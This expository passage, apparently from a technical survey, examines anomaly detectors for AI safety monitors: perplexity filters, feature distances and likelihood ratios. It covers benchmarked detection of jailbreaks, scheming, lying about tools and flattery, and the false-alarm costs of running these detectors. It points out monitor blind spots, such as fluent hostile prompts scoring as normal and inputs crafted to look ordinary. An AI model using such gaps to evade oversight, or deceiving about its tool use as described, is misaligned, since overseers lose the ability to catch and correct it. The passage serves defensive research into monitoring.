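Perplexity is high when the wording is hard to predict, as in garbled text or strings of random characters. Google DeepMind's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) says a perplexity filter will probably work only on hostile prompts that people cannot read. It also notes that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so one threshold may not suit every topic.

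A fluent request for something unusual can go unflagged because each word follows predictably from the ones before it. Flows trained on photographs fail similarly when they give a high likelihood to any image whose pixels are easy to predict. A message that repeats one word a thousand times is comparable to a plain grey image, and its perplexity is very low after the first few repetitions.

Averaging over tokens can also hide a short anomaly. Suppose each of a conversation's 500 tokens has a negative log-probability of 2.5 nats, which gives a perplexity of 12.2. If five of them have 10 nats instead, the average rises by only 0.075 nats and the perplexity becomes 13.1. In a ten-token window containing those five, the average would be 6.25 nats, a perplexity of more than 500. The Gemini report describes such windows, but a harmless web address can raise a window's average just as much.

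Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measured what perplexity adds to a guard model, a classifier trained to recognize unsafe conversations. They tested seven kinds of failure that were absent from its training data. They computed perplexity with a language model fine-tuned on safe conversations, and Mahalanobis distance from the guard model's activations. They added these scores to the guard's score and set each threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the percentage of failures detected with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

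| Failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Lying about a missing or failed tool | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
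| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |

Feng and colleagues report that using the two scores together raised average detection from 38.8% to 45.7%. Those averages include a familiar kind of unsafe conversation, which the guard already caught about 91% of the time. For the seven unfamiliar failures alone, average detection rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

Perplexity helped more than distance with flattery, where many words in the reply are unusual for the training data. It did not help with deception about tools, where only a few tokens reveal the problem. The perplexity of individual tokens confirmed this difference.

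### Feature distances and likelihood ratios

Feature distances can detect unfamiliar text much better than perplexity does. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, compared the two on a model trained to summarize BBC news articles. The anomalies were articles from two other news collections, Reddit posts and chat conversations. Perplexity averaged an AUROC of 0.638, and Mahalanobis distance on features of the model's output averaged 0.860. On one of the news collections, perplexity scored 0.417, so it tended to rank the unfamiliar articles as more normal than the BBC's. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of BBC articles, perplexity caught 22% of the articles in that collection, while Mahalanobis distance caught only 11%.

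Feature distances can also lose information through averaging, because they often use the mean feature vector of all tokens. In an example from Hofmann and colleagues, each normal text has two tokens with features near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while each anomalous text has tokens with features near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to (0, 0), so a distance computed from the mean cannot separate them. Their method learns several weighted averages that emphasize different tokens. On features of the input articles, it reached a mean AUROC of 0.989, compared with 0.884 for the Mahalanobis distance.

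A likelihood ratio for text usually compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from, which cancels much of the effect of rare words and awkward grammar. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) object that this requires running two large models and that the base model has to cover all the anomalies.

Ratios also work on activations. Johnston and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to activations from trusted prompts and another to activations from the unlabelled test prompts, then divided the first density by the second. On Mistral, this ratio had a mean AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.816 for the Mahalanobis distance. But anomalies were common in their test data, so the second Gaussian could describe them. If only one input in ten thousand is anomalous, a density fitted to all incoming prompts will mostly describe normal ones.

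Another ratio, the relative Mahalanobis distance, is the distance to normal data minus the distance to a general background. In preliminary tests by Johnston and colleagues, it did worse than the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

### Unusual and harmful inputs

A detector trained on normal inputs can find harmful ones only if they are unusual in a way that its score measures. Ganguly and colleagues argue that hostile prompts must depart from typical language to exploit a model, but in their own comparison the results depended heavily on the score. A mixture of Gaussians fitted to feature vectors of safe prompts had AUROCs between 0.23 and 0.54 on six sets of harmful or adversarial requests, so it usually ranked those requests as more normal than safe ones.

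Their method did better, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.97 in one version. It uses three text encoders to measure how close each prompt lies to its neighbours, then models the density of those measures. Two of the four measures per encoder also depend on the other prompts in the test batch, so results could change when harmful prompts are rare. The safe and harmful prompts came from different collections, so length or style may explain part of the separation.

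Input length can have a large effect on detection results. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) tested several scores on small language models. One score separated spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 0.919, which fell to 0.530 after Saghir matched the two groups by length.

Saghir also found that distance can rank toxic text as less unusual than non-toxic text. The features summarized how a model's activations change from layer to layer. On length-matched texts from a hate speech dataset, a classifier trained on labelled examples achieved an AUROC of 0.644, but distance from non-toxic examples achieved only 0.444. The same reversal occurred with ironic tweets, while distance ranked spam and jailbreaks correctly in most tests.

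The reason is similar to that in the earlier example of a Gaussian with half the spread. A group's mean squared distance from the normal centre equals the squared distance between the two centres plus the group's total variance around its own centre. Suppose nine independent features each have variance 1 in normal text, so the mean squared distance is 9. If toxic texts have a centre one unit away but a variance of only 0.64 per feature, their mean squared distance is 1 + 9 × 0.64 = 6.76, so they look more normal than normal text. In Saghir's data, the toxic texts had a more distant centre and a smaller spread. Giving both groups the same spread raised the AUROC for toxic text from 0.444 to 0.545, but lowered it for spam from 0.742 to 0.636.

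Some systems check separately whether an input is unusual and whether it is harmful. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) measures the distance from an input to the average known-safe input and to the average known-unsafe one, and flags it as unusual only if both distances are large. A classifier trained on labelled attacks can be more accurate on the kinds it has seen. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 97% accuracy on jailbreaks and 83% on false statements by the model. But such a classifier needs examples of each problem in advance.

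Harmless unusual text can still deserve attention, because a model may be less reliable on it. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. The probes became less accurate as rewording raised the statements' perplexity.

People may also craft inputs to look ordinary to a detector, so a low anomaly score does not establish that an input is safe.

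### A million inputs a day

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when anomalies are rare. Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, of which 100 are anomalous, and its detector catches 90% of anomalies with a false positive rate of 1%. The detector catches 90 anomalies and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal inputs. Its precision, the share of flagged inputs that are anomalous, is 90 / 10,089, or 0.9%. At two minutes per flagged input, human review takes 336 hours a day, or about 42 eight-hour shifts.

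This detector is also much better than most of those described above. If normal and anomalous scores follow Gaussians with equal spread, catching 90% of anomalies at a false positive rate of 1% requires an AUROC of about 0.995. At the same false positive rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.741, the mean for distance on Llama's activations, would catch about 8 of the 100 anomalies. One with an AUROC of 0.581, the mean for flow density, would catch about 2. Both would still raise about 10,000 false alarms.

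Raising the threshold improves precision but misses more anomalies. The table shows the trade-off for the detector with an AUROC of 0.995.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Anomalies caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 70 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 46 | 31% |

Thresholds for low false positive rates are also hard to calibrate. At 0.01%, an engineer needs a million normal inputs to have 100 above the threshold. Feng and colleagues had 2,160 safe test conversations, so even their 1% threshold depended on about 22 of them.

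Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that needs little compute, then checking the inputs it flags with one that needs more. If the second detector also caught 90% of anomalies with a 1% false positive rate, and its errors were independent of the first's, the pair would catch 81 anomalies and raise 100 false alarms, a precision of 45%.

It is hard to find detectors that are independent of each other. Johnston and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor worked on almost exactly the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was only 0.60 with a detector that used estimates of how parts of the network affected the answer, so a second stage of that kind may add more. But simply combining the two kinds of score did not improve their results.

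### Drift in ordinary use

As people start using a model for new tasks, in new languages and to discuss new events, the scores of normal inputs can move past a threshold set on older data. If normal scores follow a Gaussian and their mean rises by half a standard deviation, a false positive rate of 1% becomes 3.4%. The service with a million inputs a day would then have about 34,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

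A sudden change in the inputs can cause many more false alarms. Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili and scored them with the thresholds they had set on familiar data. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With perplexity added it flagged 10.9%, and with Mahalanobis distance 98.4%. If 2% of the million daily inputs were in Swahili, the version with Mahalanobis distance would wrongly flag 19,680 of them, about twice as many as all the other false alarms together.

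Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's normal data reduced the false-alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, or about 1,520 false alarms a day in this example. Average detection of harmful conversations stayed at 44.8%, but the researchers measured this on their original test sets, so the result does not show whether the updated detector would catch harmful conversations in Swahili.

An engineer also has to check new examples before treating them as normal, or the detector will learn to accept anomalies. Keenan and colleagues found that their method's performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the same hidden trigger as the anomalies. They also mention automatically adjusting the threshold based on recent scores. This can keep the number of alarms steady as ordinary use changes, but if anomalies become common, the threshold will rise and let more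 of them through.
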